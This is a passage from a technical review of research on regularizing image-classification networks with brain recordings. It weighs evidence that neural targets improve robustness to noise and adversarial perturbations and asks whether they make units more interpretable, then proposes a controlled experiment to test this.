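Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, measured how much noise the predictions remove. They showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times each and the rest once. The researchers averaged over the repeats to estimate how similar the neurons' responses to any two of the 100 photographs were. Similarities computed from a model's predictions correlated with these estimates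 at 0.73, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings. The model also used the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which helped separate responses to the picture from the effects of movement.

However, a network trained on predicted brain responses also learns the errors of the model that predicts them. If that model is built on a pretrained image network, like the macaque V4 models described earlier, it may also pass on features that come from the image network rather than from the brain.

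### Matching similarities in the mouse cortex

Li and colleagues didn't train their network to predict individual neurons. Instead, they trained it so that two images with similar responses in the mouse would also have similar activations in the network. They took the predicted responses to each image, gave reliable neurons more weight, subtracted the average over all images, and scaled the resulting list of numbers eᵢ to a length of 1. The similarity of images i and j is the dot product

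Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ,

which is 1 for identical patterns of activity, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers calculated this for every pair of the 5,000 photographs that the mice had seen once, about 12.5 million pairs, and averaged the results over eight recording sessions.

They then trained a ResNet-18 to name the objects in grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For each pair of mouse photographs, the combined loss was

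L = L_task + α(arctanh S_network − arctanh S_brain)²,

where L_task measures mistakes in naming objects, S_network is the similarity of the network's activations for the two photographs, and α sets the strength of the neural objective. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors there cost more. If the network's similarity is 0.2 and the target is 0.5, the penalty is 0.12 before multiplying by α. For 0.6 and 0.9, the gap is the same but the penalty is 0.61. S_network was a weighted average over five layers. The network learned the weights during training, and usually put nearly all the weight on one of the earlier layers.

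At the highest level of random noise, the regularized network classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without regularization. It was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. Similarities calculated directly from the raw recordings did not produce this improvement. Shuffled similarities and similarities taken from another image network helped, but less than the predicted similarities did.

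The researchers also looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network give a wrong answer, measuring each change by how much it altered the most affected pixel. The median smallest change was 0.0025 without regularization, 0.0030 with a random similarity matrix and 0.0034 with the predicted similarities. The random matrix, which contained no information about how the mice had responded to particular images, therefore produced more than half of the improvement. A network trained specifically to resist such changes reached 0.029.

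### Monkey neurons and damaged photographs

Li and colleagues used predictions only for photographs the mice had seen. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used them for a whole training set. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed 24,075 photographs, and trained a model to predict the responses. They then used the model to label the training set's 100,000 small grey photographs with each neuron's predicted response. A VGG-19 learned to name the objects in these photographs and, from one of its earlier layers, to reproduce the predicted responses.

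The researchers tested the network on photographs damaged in 14 ways, each at five strengths. Training on the predicted responses improved accuracy for 9 of the 14, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion, but didn't help with simulated weather. A network trained on shuffled responses, which no longer matched their photographs, did no better than one trained only to name objects.

In another comparison, they replaced the monkeys with an artificial network that had been trained to cope with damaged photographs. They used this network's responses to undamaged photographs to train a new network, which became almost as robust although its training included no damaged photographs. So a system's responses to undamaged photographs can transfer its robustness to another system, even if the first system isn't a brain.

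Safarani and colleagues also examined what the trained layer represents by reconstructing pictures from its activations. They limited the total contrast so that each reconstruction could show only what affected the layer most. For noisy photographs, reconstructions from the network trained only to name objects contained more of the noise, while those from the monkey-trained network emphasised edges and object outlines. For 70 clean photographs, the monkey-trained network's reconstructions also had more of their contrast in regions likely to attract a viewer's gaze. The researchers call this analysis purely correlational. It describes what the whole layer preserves, and the layer could preserve outlines even if none of its units had a clear meaning.

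Later work has used brain areas more closely involved in recognising objects. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, trained models to predict fMRI recordings from seven human visual areas, then used each model to guide a separate ResNet-18. Robustness increased from the early areas to the later ones. Networks guided by later areas were also more likely to name objects by shape than by texture. For example, they more often chose "llama" for a picture with the shape of a llama and the texture of broccoli. Networks guided by an untrained model, or by responses to the wrong images, were about as easy to fool as an ordinary network.

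These results concern a network's answers, not its units. So do the four studies of brain-based training that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares in a table. The benefit reported for each is the gain in accuracy under noise, attacks or other changes to the images.

### Why robustness isn't enough

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, gave a reason to expect robust networks to be easier to understand. It describes evidence that their gradients look more meaningful to people, because they tend to follow visible parts of the object instead of looking like noise. But according to the review, such claims rest mostly on visualizations and need to be checked with psychophysics experiments.

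The 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues provides part of that check, because it included a ResNet-50 trained for robustness. People predicted its units about as well as those of the other networks. Robustness clearly doesn't guarantee units that are much easier to predict, though it could still help modestly.

Another reason for caution is that the neural objectives don't favour individual channels. A readout can undo mixing between channels. Li and colleagues chose similarities partly because they are a tighter constraint. Most ways of mixing the channels change the similarities, but rotating the channels does not.

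Suppose a layer has two channels, and its activations are (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for leaves. The dot product is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the activations are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the dot product is still 0. The second channel now has the same value for stripes and leaves, so it no longer distinguishes them, but the similarity penalty is exactly the same. (Subtracting the average activations first doesn't change this, because the average rotates too.)

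The neural objective can therefore change which information a layer contains, but it doesn't encourage the network to give each feature its own channel. Only something else, such as ReLU, can do that. Brain-based training could still help indirectly if it made a network rely less on faint textures and more on shapes, because people might then find more of its channels or learned directions easy to recognise.

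### Replacing the brain with pixels

Even the gain in robustness may not require brain data. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, repeated the method of Li and colleagues and compared the predicted mouse similarities with a much simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the photographs' pixel values after subtracting the mean. The two measures correlated at 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variation in the predicted similarities.

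Plain pixel similarity was only a partial substitute as a training target. It made the network somewhat more robust to random noise and to one type of attack, but not to attacks designed on another network. The researchers then simplified the target further, setting it to almost 1 for image pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, almost −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others.

This target made the network about as robust to noise and the two types of attack as the predicted mouse similarities did. Neither target helped against a third attack, SimBA. Attias and colleagues also got useful gains when they used as few as 100 photographs for the similarity objective.

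The thresholded target suggests a simple explanation for the gain. A photograph with a little added noise has pixels very similar to the original's, and the network has learned to give such pairs almost the same activations, which doesn't require a concept of an object. Like other brain-regularized networks, it also became less sensitive to fine detail, which contains much of the noise.

The result seriously challenges the idea that these networks owe their robustness to features found only in brains. Its implications for other brain areas are less clear. V1 responds to simple local patterns, so the similarities between its responses to different images should resemble the similarities between the images' pixels. The same may not hold for the later areas that Shao and colleagues used. Attias and colleagues also compared the networks' accuracy, not the meaning of their units. Equally robust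 networks can have different features, so pixel-trained and brain-trained networks could still differ in interpretability.

Another reason for caution is that shuffled brain data can also improve a network. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), which trained networks on similarities from monkey V1, describes a control that randomly reassigns the responses to other images. Each neuron keeps the same range of responses, but they no longer correspond to the picture. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) reports that shuffled data improved accuracy as much as real data, with final accuracies within 0.4% of each other, though real data gave more protection against attacks. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, warn that such controls sometimes reproduce much of the reported benefit of brain data.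 A study of interpretability needs the same control, because any additional objective may change how a network's units respond.

### The four-week test

Li and colleagues planned to look at what excites the units of their regularized networks, but left this for future work. Pogoncheff (2024), in *Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment*, asked directly whether training on brain activity makes units more interpretable. The project was a runner-up for the interpretability prize of an AI alignment course, whose organisers published a summary of Pogoncheff's *Can Neural Encoding Strategies in Humans be Useful for AI Alignment?*

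Pogoncheff trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then trained a copy of it to predict human fMRI activity in V4 from the copy's final features. The target was recorded activity rather than a model's predictions, so the method is similar but not identical to that of Li and colleagues. To help preserve the copy's ability to classify objects, Pogoncheff also trained it to reproduce the original network's outputs.

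Pogoncheff then calculated the Interpretability Index for the units in the last stage, using LPIPS distances without reversing their sign, so lower values mean more interpretable units.

| Network | Index (lower is better) | Standard deviation across units | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.354 | 0.050 | 93.25% |
| Tuned on V4 | 0.322 | 0.040 | 87.43% |

The difference in the Index is 0.032. Dividing it by the typical spread among units, √((0.050² + 0.040²)/2) = 0.045, gives about 0.7 standard deviations. If the scores in each network follow a bell curve, a random unit from the tuned network scores better than a random unit from the original about 69% of the time. The change is substantial on this scale, but the two networks' scores still overlap a great deal.

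Pogoncheff reports that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01). But the test treats each unit as independent evidence, and all the units come from one original network and one tuned copy. With several hundred units in each, even a small difference would be significant. The test shows that these two networks differ, but it doesn't show that tuning on V4 usually has this effect. Another copy, tuned from a different random start, might show no improvement, and Pogoncheff acknowledges that the result could be luck.

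The tuned network's loss of accuracy could also explain the result. Its error rate rose from 6.75% to 12.57%, and less accurate networks tended to have higher scores in the large automatic comparison described earlier. Tuning on V4 may have made the units simpler by partly undoing what the network had learned about naming objects. Comparing the tuned network with an equally accurate one trained without brain data would help test this.

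The copy also trained on different pictures, because the people in the scanner saw photographs of everyday scenes instead of CIFAR-10 images. Training on those scenes might change the units whatever the target was. If training to match shuffled fMRI responses or pixel similarities improved the Index by the same amount, the improvement wouldn't be due to V4.

The Index is the weakest part of the evidence. LPIPS matched human answers well only in the first two of a ResNet-50's four stages, and Pogoncheff measured units in the fourth. People might therefore not find the tuned units any clearer. Nobody took part in a forced-choice test or tried to describe the units.

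The project is therefore a reason to run a proper experiment, but it provides hardly any evidence about how that experiment would turn out. Pogoncheff planned to test more networks and brain areas, but the project's repository contains results for only this pair of networks.

### Networks trained only on the brain

The closest later evidence comes from networks that were never trained to name objects. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) started with random weights and trained networks only to predict fMRI recordings from people viewing everyday scenes. They trained a separate network for each of four brain regions known for responding to faces, bodies, written words and places. They then turned each voxel's readout into a unit and ran Network Dissection.

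In the network for the face region, the median IoU with the label "head" (there was no separate label for faces) was 0.125, and the best units reached 0.20. The best head detector in an AlexNet trained to name objects scored 0.15, and the median among its head detectors was 0.08. Untrained networks of the same design matched only labels such as sky, grass and road, probably because of colour. Training on brain responses therefore produced units that fit the label "head" well, even though the training used no head labels.

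However, the units tested were readouts for voxels in a region that scientists had identified by its response to faces, so a network that predicts those voxels accurately should respond to heads. Each readout adds up many hidden channels, so it could be interpretable even if every channel is polysemantic. The experiment shows that a brain region can supply interpretable directions, but not that training on the region makes a network's own channels more interpretable.

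Khosla and Wehbe also trained a network on the face region without any photographs of people. The median IoU with "head" fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but "head" was still by far the most common label. Synthetic images for two of the units showed concentric circles. These units may respond to a round pattern that heads share with other things. If so, "head" describes where they are usually active better than what they detect.

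A network trained on the whole ventral stream, the brain areas most involved in recognising objects, had units for only a narrow range of things. Its 28,910 voxel units matched heads, signboards, skin and food, with a few for things like sky and windows. None matched cars, doors or chairs. Networks trained to name objects have detectors for a much wider range. If brain-based training makes some features clearer by concentrating on a few categories, the network as a whole may not be easier to understand.

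Training on human similarity judgments has more support so far than training on predicted brain responses, based on the workshop paper on the adjusted DINOv2 network. Colin and colleagues also suggest training on odd-one-out judgments, because they found a link between interpretability and agreement with people about broad categories. They found no link between interpretability and relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

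Training on V1 mainly teaches a network which images look alike in their details, as the comparison with pixels shows. If agreement about broad categories is what makes features clearer, later visual areas are a better source of training data than V1.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A convincing experiment would train many copies of one network on the same images for the same number of steps, changing only the second objective. The main group would be trained to match similarities predicted for a later visual area, preferably by a model trained from scratch on brain recordings. The table lists four control groups and the explanation each would help rule out if the brain-trained networks had clearer features.

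| Control group's second objective | Explanation it would help to rule out |
|---|---|
| None | The features would have become clearer with ordinary training |
| Predicted responses assigned to the wrong images | Any additional objective of this kind makes features clearer |
| Thresholded pixel similarities | Treating near-identical pictures alike is enough |
| Similarities from an ordinary image network | Any good visual features would do as a target |

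A sixth group should train on human similarity judgments. There is some evidence that this works, so this group would show whether the experiment is sensitive enough to detect a real improvement.

The researchers should first check that the main group has become more brain-like, using recordings not used in training. Otherwise, a negative result could just mean that the training had failed. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* is a good example of such a check. It trained networks on fMRI and found that they also became more similar to EEG recordings from other people.

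*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on neural data consistently lowered accuracy on ImageNet, and that more aggressive training increased both the match with the brain and the loss of accuracy. Each group should therefore include networks trained with several strengths of the second objective. The researchers could then plot interpretability against accuracy and compare the groups at equal accuracy.

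Human judges should decide the result, because automatic scores are least reliable where they are needed most. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of the kinds they tested can verify that a vision SAE's features are interpretable. People could take a forced-choice test that includes moderately exciting images as well as extreme ones. Some participants should see uninformative references, to measure how often people in each group choose correctly by elimination. In another task, people could click where they expect a feature to be active, while others click without being given an explanation. The researchers should test both channels and learned directions, since the second objective might make the layer's features clearer without aligning them with its channels.

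The number of networks matters more than the number of units. If the average human scores of networks in the same group have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, researchers would need about eight networks per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. Six groups would require 48 networks. In the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 random units per network with at least 63 participants. At that study's cost of about $16 per unit, testing 84 channels in each of the 48 networks would cost roughly $63,000, and testing the learned directions would cost extra. The researchers could save money by asking fewer people about each unit. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features made a network's average more stable than repeating trials on the same ones.

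Training networks to match brain responses worse would provide further evidence. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained some language models to match brain recordings better and others to match them worse. It trained control models the same way as the second group, but with the recordings in the wrong order. A vision experiment could copy this design. If resemblance to the brain makes features clearer, people's scores should rise for the networks trained to match better and fall for those trained to match worse, relative to controls with the same accuracy. If scores rise for both, something else in the training is making the features clearer.
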